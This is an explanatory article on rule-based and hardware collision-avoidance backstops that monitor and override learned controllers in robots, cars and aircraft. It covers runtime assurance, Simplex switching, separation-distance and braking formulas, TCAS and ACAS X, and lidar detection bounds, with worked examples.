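# Non-learned collision-avoidance backstops beside learned agents in shared spaces

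## What is a non-learned backstop, and why put one beside a learned agent?

A collision-avoidance backstop is a separate layer in a machine, built from fixed rules or hardware, that intervenes only to prevent a collision. Another controller runs the machine the rest of the time. In a growing number of robots, cars, drones and aircraft, that controller is a learned agent, meaning software, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules engineers wrote. Examples of backstops are the laser scanner that cuts a warehouse robot's motor when somebody walks in front of it and the emergency brake in a car. Engineers call the general design runtime assurance. A simple component, checked in advance, monitors a controller that nobody has fully verified and can override it while it runs.

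The idea is older than learned agents. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), less than two years in service, then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with this rescue, even though the unverified controller was a person. The design of a backstop does not depend on what produces the commands it checks, so evidence from human pilots and drivers also bears on learned agents, but only to the extent that people and networks go wrong in similar ways.

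### One command, two layers

*Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (Golemo, Moniz and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that leads a blind person by a handle. Its sensors are a camera, a lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and encoders in the handle that measure where the person is walking. Onboard software merges the readings into a small top-down picture of the surroundings. The learned agent is a neural network trained by trial and error in a simulator. Four times a second, it takes the latest three pictures and outputs a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate.

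Before that command reaches the legs, a monitor compares it with the raw lidar points. The trigger, the condition under which the backstop intervenes, is a distance here. As the robot nears something in front, the backstop progressively lowers the forward speed, then sets it to zero at a critical distance. It also blocks sideways motion toward a nearby object, and if the robot is already too close, it applies a small sideways speed away from it. If nothing is nearby, the command passes through unchanged. The backup action is what the machine does once the backstop has taken over, and an intervention is any occasion on which the backstop changes the agent's command.

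Milo's agent regains control as soon as the obstacle is out of the way. Hobbs and colleagues call this an unlatched design. A latched design continues the backup action until a separate release condition is met. For example, Auto GCAS keeps flying the aircraft until it is on a collision-free course, and some systems wait for a human operator to reset them.

The backstop was running throughout, but it did not prevent every contact. On a wooden bridge, the robot had two collisions at higher speeds, and the researchers had to step in. In a tight turn around obstacles, it touched a planter in two of three runs. These are very small numbers. Slow lidar updates are one plausible cause, since Golemo and colleagues list them as a bottleneck at higher walking speeds. Timing matters even at a slow walk. At one metre per second, a robot covers 25 centimetres between two of the agent's commands, the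 same distance that the researchers marked on the floor as dangerously close.

For anything faster, distance alone makes a poor trigger. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It will hit the wall in about 14 milliseconds, and no brake can stop it in time. A backstop has to act while its backup action still works, so it has to predict the machine's motion. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no limit now can lead to states from which a crash is unavoidable. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) use counterexamples to show that a popular type of monitor, which simulates the agent's future path and switches only when that path enters a forbidden region, can hand over too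 late. By then, inertia and delay have used up the room that the backup controller needed.

### Why learned agents resist verification

Commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one that occurs once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of a thousand aircraft flying nonstop would need about 114 years to log that many hours. Flight testing alone cannot establish such a low rate, so engineers also write down requirements and show from the design that the controller meets them in every case. This is hard to do for a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues mention attempts to prove properties of neural controllers, but judge that the complexity of these systems often rules out rigorous guarantees.

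A good average score is weak evidence that a learned agent can handle situations that are uncommon in its training data, such as debris, aggressive cut-ins and unpredictable pedestrians. IT-Online's *At 140 years old, Mercedes-Benz unveils Nvidia-powered S-Class* (2026), which largely relays company text, lists all three among the cases a self-driving car must handle. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, survey agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, and argue that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. In their hypothetical example, a series of errors, none necessarily large, leaves a robot too little time to stop for an obstacle hidden from view. The robot's internal state loses the obstacle's location, the model predicts a clear path, the planner selects that path, and execution is delayed.

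Planning can also amplify a model's mistakes, because a planner that searches for the best-looking action tends to choose actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A network trained to collect reward may discard information that matters for safety but not for reward, and a test of task performance would not reveal the loss.

A backstop avoids much of this by doing less. It has no route to finish and no passenger to keep comfortable, so the people verifying it can ignore those goals. According to Hobbs and colleagues, verifying it does not get harder as the agent grows more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat the work each time they change the agent. The second advantage may matter more if they retrain the agent every few weeks.

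The difference in size shows in the inputs. Milo's network takes in 360,000 numbers at each step (three colour pictures of 200 by 200 pixels). The safety module in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) takes in 11 lidar distances, measured in evenly spaced directions across the front of the robot. Its developers verified the module offline, in simulation, and moved it to a real robot without repeating the verification, on condition that the readings stay within the bounds assumed in the verification.

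The drawback is that the backstop can overrule the agent while having less information. Eleven distance readings can't show whether an obstacle is a child or a cardboard box, and they cover nothing behind the robot. Milo has a milder version of this problem. Its agent sometimes steers close to an obstacle on purpose to give the blind person more room, but its backstop uses lidar points and the robot's own position, and brakes to protect the robot. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that runtime assurance is no substitute for having some confidence in the main controller.

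### Three families of backstop

Hardware proximity stops are the simplest backstops. A safety laser scanner on a warehouse robot sweeps a beam through a plane and stops the drive if it detects anything inside a preset zone. A bumper with a contact switch stops the drive when it touches something. Neither device computes what the object is or where it is heading.

Rule-based avoidance systems compute somewhat more. A car's automatic emergency braking system uses radar or a camera to estimate whether the car is about to hit something ahead, and brakes without waiting for the driver. The airborne collision-avoidance system on airliners, TCAS, queries the transponders (radio devices that reply with identity and altitude) of nearby aircraft and instructs the crew to climb or descend when a collision is close. It cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. Auto GCAS is also rule-based,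 and on the F-16 it has only one backup action, which is to roll to wings level and then pull up at 5 g.

Carmakers now put much larger rule-based systems beside learned drivers. NVIDIA says its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses an AI system for core driving and a parallel "classical safety stack" for redundancy and guardrails. This is the supplier's own account, and Market Business News' *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving* notes that the companies' release on extending their partnership includes no independent safety results.

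*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) defines a safety filter as a layer that changes another controller's command as little as necessary to satisfy a safety condition. The filter recalculates at every control step, and if half braking is enough, it brakes by half. The Simplex architecture, by contrast, switches the machine over to a backup controller. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number computed from the machine's state that stays positive while the state is safe. The filter rejects any command that would reduce the number too fast. *Safety with Agency* (2025) lists other ways to build a filter, including reachability analysis, which finds the states from which a machine can still avoid failure. Milo's backstop is a very simple filter. At the complex end, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) concerns control barrier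 functions on a VISTA F-16 jet.

### How a backstop goes wrong

A missed hazard is a real collision risk that a layer does not respond to in time, for example when lift doors close on someone's arm. A needless intervention is a response when no collision would have happened, for example when a car brakes hard for a plastic bag. With the same sensors, triggering earlier generally reduces missed hazards but increases needless interventions.

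Whether a missed hazard or a false alarm is worse depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues note that lift doors should almost never miss a person, while false alarms are tolerable because people can usually take the stairs. For Auto GCAS, false alarms are the greater concern. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Its designers ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order, because a backstop can't prevent collisions once its users have disabled it.

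A common-cause failure is one fault or condition that disables both layers at once, as when a blown fuse cuts power to two smoke alarms. Both of Milo's layers read the same lidar, so a blocked lidar would degrade both, though the agent also has a camera. Wang and colleagues describe a less visible version, in which a learned model and the component that evaluates it share training data or internal representations and therefore share errors. Bad input can also make the backstop itself dangerous. If a navigation unit failed, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the system monitors its inputs and does not activate when a supporting subsystem has failed.

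### Where the boundary is unclear

Many real systems combine learned and non-learned parts. An emergency brake may follow a fixed rule about time to collision but depend on trained image recognition to detect the pedestrian. NVIDIA argues that robots working outside safety cages need "AI-driven safety", and reports that Agility, the maker of the humanoid robot Digit, is building NVIDIA's platform into its human-detection system. In *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario*, Farrell, Li and colleagues (2025) use partly learned control barrier functions to protect warehouse workers.

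A rule can be fixed in use even if optimisation produced it. Miller and colleagues use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to find the rule that switches between the untrusted controller and the backup. Once training ends, the rule maps each state to one of the two controllers and can stay fixed. Even Auto GCAS was designed partly from data. In a 1995 study, pilots dived toward the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to, and designers used the results to set a 1.5-second criterion for when a recovery counts as nuisance-free.

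For verification, a rule's form seems to matter more than its origin. A small fixed rule can be checked exhaustively whether a person or an optimiser produced it. But if the rule gets its input from a learned detector, the whole problem of verifying a learned system returns, because the detector has to be verified too.

### Checked alone, used in traffic

A shared environment is a space where other machines or people move and react to what a machine does. In a corridor, two people who meet may both step to the same side, and on a road, a driver who stops suddenly may force the car behind to brake. Such spaces are hard to test in. Golemo and colleagues planned to measure how the robot Milo passes two people walking toward it at a fixed pace, but found little repeatability between runs. They also observed that people often walk up to the robot out of curiosity, which simulated obstacles don't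 do unless they are programmed to.

A backstop's guarantee applies to a model of the system. Hobbs and colleagues write that a properly assured mechanism keeps the system safe whichever controller issues the commands, but that the guarantee is invalid when the real system departs significantly from the model. The real system can depart from the model when neighbours react, for example.

In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated about 65 drones in city airspace, each with a learned agent that adjusted its speed. With accurate positions, the agents had almost no near mid-air collisions (two aircraft passing within 100 metres of each other). They then corrupted the satellite positions and added a hand-designed filter based on a control barrier function. The filter could nearly always find a command that met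 its safety condition, but near mid-air collisions did not measurably fall. In its most cautious setting, the filter overrode almost every command when the position errors were small, again without any gain.

This was a simulation with deliberately misleading position errors and only three possible commands (slow down, hold, speed up). Zongo and Wei do not conclude that such filters fail in general. They attribute the result to a mismatch between the filter, which looks one second ahead, and the agents, which had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps. The filter's forecast also varies only its own aircraft's speed, although every neighbour is also adjusting its speed.

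## How does a backstop decide that it must act?

Every trigger depends on a forecast. The backstop measures where things are, applies a rule for how they will move, and compares the room left with the room its backup action needs. Many triggers look further ahead than the one second used in Zongo and Wei's drone filter, or make more pessimistic assumptions about what other people and machines might do. Both choices tend to cause more needless interventions.

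### Robots near people

An industrial robot must slow down or stop when its measured distance from a person drops below the protective separation distance. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) defines this as the shortest permitted distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot and any person in the shared workspace. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Many papers still cite that document, but ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current edition of ISO 10218-2, now includes most of its content. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the editions and reports that the distance formulas are in a new Annex L, which is a binding part of the standard.

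The formula is a sum of six distances:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sp is the protective separation distance.
- Sh is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes.
- Sr is how far the robot moves before its brakes engage.
- Ss is how far it moves while braking.
- C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Zd and Zr are the uncertainties in the person's position and the robot's. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* puts Zr at about 0.1 millimetres for a robot arm, which is small enough to ignore.

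The same paper rewrites the first three distances as speeds and times. Suppose a robot moves at speed v toward a person who walks toward it at speed w. The robot reacts after T seconds and then brakes evenly at a rate a. The sum becomes:

Sp = w(T + v/a) + vT + v²/(2a) + C + Zd + Zr

The table shows this calculation for a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, braking at 2 m/s², a person walking at 1.6 m/s, and a combined 0.2 metres for the last three terms.

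| Part of the distance | Robot at 2 m/s | Robot at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.92 m | 1.12 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 0.40 m | 0.20 m |
| Robot's travel while braking | 1.00 m | 0.25 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Protective separation distance | 3.52 m | 1.77 m |

The person's walking makes up more than half of the total in both columns, because the person keeps coming for as long as the robot takes to stop. For the same reason, every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 36 centimetres at 2 m/s. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that functional-safety standards require designers to use the worst-case running time of their software in this calculation, rather than the average. This matters for the paper's framework because it uses deep learning to sense people. The framework omits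 the braking term Ss, since it aims to slow the robot early enough that it never has to stop. This removes a metre from the total in the 2 m/s example, which seems acceptable only if a separate stop function covers the cases where slowing down is not enough.

Fast reactions can shrink the distance a lot. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 0.236 metres for a UR10e robot arm moving at 5 m/s, with a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, a stopping time of 100 milliseconds and a stopping distance of 5 centimetres. That figure leaves out C and Zd, which depend on the sensor. It also looks optimistic, because an arm that brakes at a constant rate from 5 m/s to zero in 100 milliseconds travels 25 centimetres, not 5.

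Designers can also run the formula backwards. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) turns it into a speed limit that depends on the current separation S. Solving the sum above for the robot's speed, with all the allowances folded into C, gives:

v = √(w² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − w

With the numbers from the table, the robot may move at 2 m/s when the person is 3.52 metres away and at about 0.43 m/s when the person is 1 metre away. It must have stopped by the time the person is 0.52 metres away. A robot that obeys this limit slows down gradually as someone approaches, so it rarely has to stop suddenly.

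The walking speed of 1.6 m/s is a default for systems that don't measure the person's speed. Someone running at 4 m/s would need a separation of 6.4 metres in the first example, so a robot that begins to stop at 3.52 metres could still be moving when the person reaches it. If the system does measure speed and the person is standing still, the distance falls to 1.6 metres. This frees a lot of floor space, but it assumes the person will not start walking in the next 1.2 seconds.

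ISO limits the standard to workplaces where the public has restricted access or none, and where the people nearby are working adults. Hartmann and colleagues add that the companion standard for robot manufacturers excludes service robots that interact with the public, so a robot guide dog such as Milo falls outside it. The physics in the formula still applies on a pavement, but the default walking speed is harder to defend there because children run.

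The standard also has a separate rule, power and force limiting, which lets the robot touch a person as long as it moves slowly enough to keep the force and pressure below a limit for that part of the body. Hartmann and colleagues report limits for 29 body regions, with separate values for clamping, where the body part can't move away, and for a brief impact, where it can recoil. Under this rule, a robot can keep moving slowly at distances where the separation formula would have stopped it.

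### Cars that follow other cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules that researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed in 2017. Its best-known rule is a minimum following distance. The rear car has to leave enough room to stop even if the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can:

d = vT + ½pT² + (v + pT)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here d is the minimum gap, v is the speed of the rear car and u is the speed of the front car. T is the rear car's response time, and p is the strongest acceleration it might apply during that time. After that, the rear car brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the formula gives a negative value, the minimum gap is zero.

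If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, p of 2 m/s², b of 4 m/s² and B of 8 m/s², the rear car travels 10.25 metres during its response time and 55.1 metres while braking. The front car needs 25 metres to stop, so the minimum gap is about 40 metres. Most of this gap comes from assuming that the front car brakes twice as hard as the rear car. If both brake at 8 m/s², the gap shrinks to about 13 metres. Whoever picks b and B therefore largely decides how the car drives, and very cautious values leave gaps that other drivers will fill.

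When a driver does cut in and leaves too short a gap, RSS assigns the blame to that driver, but the car behind still has to brake until the gap is safe again. The rule allows for hard braking by the car ahead, but not for a car that stops dead because it has hit a wall, or for a driver who is trying to cause a crash.

Automatic emergency braking usually relies on a simpler quantity, the time to collision:

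TTC = g / (v − u)

The gap g divided by the closing speed c = v − u gives the time until impact if neither car changes its speed. The system brakes when this time falls below a threshold. A car braking at rate b needs a distance of c²/(2b) to remove the closing speed, so the lowest workable threshold is that distance divided by c, or c/(2b). With braking at 8 m/s², this is 1.25 seconds for a closing speed of 20 m/s and 0.63 seconds for 10 m/s, plus the time the brakes take to build up pressure.

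The option to steer complicates the decision to brake. Moving 2 metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any forward speed. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the last chance to brake comes 1.25 seconds before impact, earlier than the last chance to swerve. A driver who means to change lanes can pass that point in no real danger, so emergency braking there would be needless. At 10 m/s, the last chance to swerve comes first. By the time braking becomes urgent, it is too late to steer away, so the system can brake with little risk of overruling a driver who had the situation under control.

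Time to collision can miss the danger when two cars travel close together at the same speed. The closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite, even if the cars are 5 metres apart at 20 m/s, where the RSS settings above call for 40 metres. Suppose the front car then brakes at 8 m/s². After half a second, the gap is 4 metres, the closing speed is 4 m/s, and the time to collision is 1 second. If the rear car triggers at that point and brakes equally hard 0.2 seconds later, it still hits the front car, though less hard than it would have without braking, at a closing speed of 5.6 m/s (about 20 km/h). RSS would have intervened much earlier, but it would also have intervened against every driver who follows at 5 metres without crashing.

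### Aircraft on converging paths

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, applies the same idea. It divides the range to the other aircraft by the closing speed to get a time called tau. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, TCAS warns the crew about nearby traffic when tau falls to 40 seconds, and issues an instruction to climb or descend at 25 seconds. The threshold for an instruction ranges from 15 seconds near the ground to 35 seconds at cruising altitude. TCAS runs a similar test on altitude, and issues an instruction only if the aircraft are on course to be close both horizontally and vertically.

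Time works better than distance because closing speeds vary so much. Two jets that meet head-on at 240 m/s each close at 480 m/s, so 25 seconds corresponds to 12 kilometres. If one jet slowly overtakes another at 10 m/s, 25 seconds corresponds to only 250 metres, and a small turn by either pilot could use that up almost at once. TCAS therefore uses a modified tau:

τ = (r² − D²) / (rc)

In this formula r is the range, c is the closing speed, and D is a fixed distance of about 1 kilometre in the altitude band above. The slow overtaking now triggers an instruction at about 1.15 kilometres, while the distance for the head-on case hardly changes.

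The 25 seconds must give the pilot time to respond. TCAS assumes that the pilot reacts after 5 seconds, then pulls up at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity until the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. The aircraft is then about 140 metres above its old path at the moment of closest approach. If the pilot takes 10 seconds to react, it is only about 100 metres above.

Tau also contains a forecast for the other aircraft, which is that it keeps its present speed and direction. An aircraft that is about to level off 1,000 feet below looks just like one that will keep climbing, because TCAS doesn't know what its pilot intends. Many needless instructions come from this situation. The other aircraft also has to reply with a correct altitude. (Two aircraft that both have TCAS agree on opposite directions, so that they don't both climb.)

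### A cost table computed in advance

According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), TCAS has performed very well, but nuisance alerts will probably increase dramatically as air traffic becomes denser. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, replaces the single straight-line forecast with a probabilistic model. United States guidance now accepts ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, alongside TCAS.

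ACAS X looks up its decisions in a table that its designers computed in advance. They describe an encounter by a few variables, mainly the altitude difference, each aircraft's vertical speed, the seconds left until the two are horizontally close, and any instruction the crew has already received. Each combination of values is a state. A model gives the probability of moving from each state to every other state within a second or so, allowing for random changes in vertical speed and pilots who respond late. The designers then assign a small penalty to an instruction to the crew, a somewhat larger one to reversing an earlier instruction, and a very large one to a near mid-air collision.

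A computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach and fills in the expected cost of every action in every state:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the total expected cost of taking action a in state s, c(s, a) is the immediate cost, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next. The sum is over all possible next states, and the minimum is over all actions a′ available in each. During the flight, ACAS X estimates how likely each state is from its noisy measurements, averages the costs over those states, and picks the action with the lowest average cost. "Do nothing" is one of the actions, so the system intervenes when doing nothing no longer has the lowest average cost.

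Suppose, with invented numbers, that a near mid-air collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an instruction carries a penalty of 10. Early in an encounter, waiting leaves a 0.5% chance of a near mid-air collision, and climbing now would reduce it to 0.1%. The expected penalty is 5 points for waiting and 11 for climbing (1 for the remaining risk and 10 for the instruction), so ACAS X waits. A few seconds later, the chances are 3% and 0.3%. The expected penalty is now 30 points for waiting and 13 for climbing, so ACAS X instructs the crew to climb. The expected penalty for waiting takes into account the option to issue an instruction later, so ACAS X can wait when the other aircraft will probably level off.

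An optimiser produced the ACAS X lookup table, but the table stays fixed in flight, so it still counts as a non-learned backstop. In TCAS, dozens of thresholds together set the balance between missed threats and needless interventions. In ACAS X, designers can adjust that balance by changing a few penalties, which makes it easier to discuss, though someone still has to decide how many needless instructions are worth one avoided near mid-air collision. The model's probabilities are assumptions about how other pilots will fly. If an aircraft makes a manoeuvre to which the model assigns a very low probability, the instruction will tend to come too late.

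### The last moment at which recovery works

Auto GCAS has an easier forecasting problem, because the ground doesn't react. Many times a second, it simulates its recovery maneuver, a roll and pull-up, from the aircraft's current position, speed and attitude, and compares the resulting path with a stored map of the terrain. It takes over only when that path is about to come within a set margin of the terrain.

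Auto GCAS simulates the recovery, including inertia and delay, rather than the path the pilot is on. It therefore avoids the late handover that Miller and colleagues criticised.

The height that a recovery needs depends strongly on the dive. For an aircraft that keeps a constant speed V and pulls n times the force of gravity from a dive angle γ, the height lost is:

h = (V²/g) × ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

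Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and ln is the natural logarithm. At 200 m/s and 5 g, an aircraft loses about 130 metres of altitude pulling out of a 30-degree dive and about 480 metres pulling out of a 60-degree dive. If it has to roll upright first, it loses another 100 metres for each second of rolling in the shallower dive and 173 metres in the steeper one. A backstop that acted at a fixed minimum altitude would either act too late in the steep dive or interrupt every low pass.

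Waiting until the last moment keeps needless interventions low because a competent pilot would almost always have pulled up by then. The 1.5-second criterion from the 1995 pilot study follows the same logic, because something is probably wrong if the pilot still hasn't acted with so little time left. But waiting also leaves little room for error. The terrain map, the navigation data and the aircraft's response to the controls all have to be about as good as the simulation assumes, and the safety margin has to cover the difference.

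Waiting until the last chance to brake is less suitable around people than around a wall, because a cyclist may turn into the car's path in the meantime.

### How far a lidar sees, and how fast a car may drive

All of these triggers depend on the sensors detecting the hazard. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied how tall an object must be for a simple lidar algorithm to detect it every time. They chose this question because missed obstacles recur in investigation reports on fatal crashes under automated control.

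A rotating lidar stacks its lasers vertically, and the gaps between the beams widen with distance, so a low object far away can sit between two beams. The Depth Clustering algorithm moves up each column of laser points and computes the slope from one point to the next. It marks a point as part of an obstacle if the slope changes by more than a set angle (10 degrees in the tests), and as ground otherwise. Two beams are always enough to detect a vertical surface. If only one beam hits an obstacle, the algorithm detects it only if the slope from the last ground point to that beam's point exceeds the set angle.

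A plot of the smallest detectable height against distance is jagged, because there is a limited number of beams. The researchers drew a straight line that never falls below the plot. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, write this detectability bound as:

y ≥ kx + b

In this inequality, y is the obstacle's height and x is its distance. The slope k is the extra height an obstacle needs for each metre of distance, and b is the line's height at zero distance. Both k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. The algorithm is certain to detect any obstacle on or above the line, provided some conditions hold. According to the 2022 paper, nobody has derived a comparable bound for the neural networks that detect objects in self-driving cars.

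Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, turn the bound into a speed limit. Suppose a regulation says that a car must avoid everything taller than some height H. The bound then gives the greatest distance at which the lidar is sure to detect such an object, (H − b)/k. The designers take this distance or the lidar's range in the current weather, whichever is shorter, and subtract a safety margin. The result, D, is the room the car has for stopping. If L is the computing delay and a the braking rate, the car needs vL + v²/(2a) metres to stop from speed v. Setting this equal to D and solving for v gives the maximum safe speed:

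v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

For the back of a sedan, 0.75 metres tall, with braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the paper gives a maximum speed of 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. That speed implies a D of about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 metres in clear air. The height bound sets the limit, so a longer-range lidar with the same beam spacing would not raise it. On a wet road with braking at 4 m/s², the same 21 metres would allow about 13 m/s.

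Weather can tighten the limit further. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. In haze, the simulated lidar's range would be 10 metres, which allows a speed of about 12 m/s. In dense fog, its range would be 1 metre. The sensor is mounted more than 2 metres above the ground, so no beam would reach the road. The algorithm needs at least one ground point in front of an obstacle, so the bound would no longer apply.

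The other conditions are easier to meet in ordinary traffic. The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, about 17 centimetres at 75 metres. Its surface must not be extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent. Most importantly, the guarantee covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away, because the formula has no term for an oncoming car, which also closes the gap while the vehicle brakes.

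The researchers tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes chosen at random from Waymo's public driving recordings. After they excluded objects too close for the roof lidar to detect, the scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had detected those too. In 153 cases the label was larger than the real object, and in 10 the algorithm had split one vehicle into two. Zero misses is a good result, but it depends on that manual review, and the sample contains no rain or fog.

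The backstop in *Perception Simplex* brakes the simulated car only when the lidar algorithm detects an obstacle that the learned detector has missed and that the car could collide with before it can stop. This avoids many needless interventions, since the learned agent has usually detected the obstacle and is already responding to it. But if the learned detector detects a truck and the planner drives into it anyway, the backstop will not intervene.

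### Earlier triggers and needless interventions

*Perception Simplex* judges collision risk by the region that an obstacle could reach, given its position, speed and maximum acceleration. The radius of this region grows with the square of time. A road user who can accelerate at 3 m/s² in any direction may be up to 1.5 metres from where their current velocity would take them after one second, and up to 13.5 metres after three seconds. A backstop that looks three seconds ahead and brakes for every possible collision would therefore brake for much of the traffic in neighbouring lanes. If it looks only one second ahead, it can ignore most of that traffic, but a fast car can't stop in one second.

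Because real hazards are also rare, most interventions are needless even when the trigger is accurate. Suppose one in 100,000 encounters would end in a collision, and a trigger catches 99% of those and misfires in 0.1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 encounters, it will respond to about one real hazard and 100 harmless situations. Denser traffic makes this worse because each machine has more neighbours that can set off a needless intervention.

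A backstop that provably never misses a hazard can still brake for things that aren't there, because the detectability bound covers only missed obstacles, not the parts of the algorithm that suppress false detections. Errors in distance also differ in their consequences. If the lidar places an obstacle too close, the car brakes too early but still avoids it. If the lidar places it too far away, the guarantee fails, so designers tend to bias the system toward short distances. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their earlier design can reduce performance substantially even when the learned layer makes no mistakes, partly because its only response is a full stop.

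To reduce both missed hazards and needless interventions, designers have to improve the forecast or shorten the time the backup action needs. In the robot example at 2 m/s, cutting the reaction time from 0.2 to 0.1 seconds lets the robot trigger at a distance 36 centimetres shorter with the same protection. Better identification can also help. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* points out that other robots and automated vehicles also enter a robot's workspace. A sensor that reliably distinguished them from people would let the robot keep the large distance only from people, but a person mistaken for a machine would lose that protection.

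A backstop always has to assume some good faith from other people. As Lee and colleagues note, an oncoming driver can swerve into a car's lane at the last moment and cause a collision that the car cannot avoid. Even in ordinary following, dropping the assumption that the front car needs some distance to stop would raise the RSS gap in the earlier example from 40 to 65 metres. Few motorways would have room for that at rush hour, so designers accept that their backstop will fail to prevent some collisions caused by behaviour they considered too unlikely to plan for.

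## How can a backstop take control from a learned agent?

Once its trigger fires, a backstop has a fraction of a second to replace the agent's command with a safer one. It can switch the machine to a backup controller, run a plan it checked earlier, alter the command, or reject it and request another from the agent.

A simple robot serves as the example for all four. It drives at 2 m/s toward a line that it must not cross, 2.75 metres ahead. It receives a new command every half second, and it can brake at up to 2 m/s², so it needs 1 metre to stop. The learned agent has missed the line and keeps commanding 2 m/s. (Half a second is slow for a real robot, but it keeps the arithmetic short.)

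### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture has three parts. The learned agent normally runs the machine. A backup controller does something simpler that engineers have proved safe. A decision module, which engineers must also verify, chooses between the two at every step. In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues compare the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

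Because of inertia, a safe next state is not enough. The decision module also needs to know the recoverable region, which is the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the machine safe from then on. Phan, Yang and colleagues, in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a check that runs once per decision period:

1. Compute every state the machine could pass through during the next period with the agent in control. All of them must be safe.
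2. Compute every state the machine could be in at the end of the period. All of them must lie in the recoverable region.
3. If both conditions hold, leave the agent in control. If either fails, switch to the backup controller.

In this version, the calculation allows for any command the agent might issue, so the check stays valid however badly the agent behaves. However, it also takes control from agents that were about to do something harmless. A less cautious version tests only the command the agent has just issued. Hobbs and colleagues give an algorithm that computes the state the command would lead to, then simulates the backup controller from there for a fixed number of steps. It accepts the command if the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in a small region that the machine never leaves under the backup controller.

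In the example, the agent's first command would bring the robot to 1.75 metres from the line. The robot could still stop before the line from there, so the decision module accepts the command. Half a second later, the same command would bring the robot to 0.75 metres from the line, but it would still need 1 metre to stop. The decision module rejects the command, the backup controller brakes fully, and the robot stops 0.75 metres short of the line.

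Designers can describe the safe states in two ways, which *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) calls explicit and implicit. An explicit description is a formula that engineers work out in advance. For the robot, the formula requires that the distance to the line minus the braking distance not be negative. With an implicit description, the software instead simulates the backup controller at every step to see whether it would succeed. Using a formula takes much less computation, but the formula may be very hard to find for complicated machines. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that a standard calculation produces a backup controller and a decision module for machines with linear dynamics and linear limits. There is no direct method for nonlinear machines.

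The machine stays safe whatever the agent does if the backup controller and the decision module are correct, the model is accurate, and the machine starts in the recoverable region. Many real systems meet only some of these conditions, including the one-tenth-scale racing car that Musau and colleagues built. They trained four agents to steer it. Two learned to imitate a conventional controller, one from camera images and one from lidar distances, and the other two used reinforcement learning. None of them encountered an obstacle in training.

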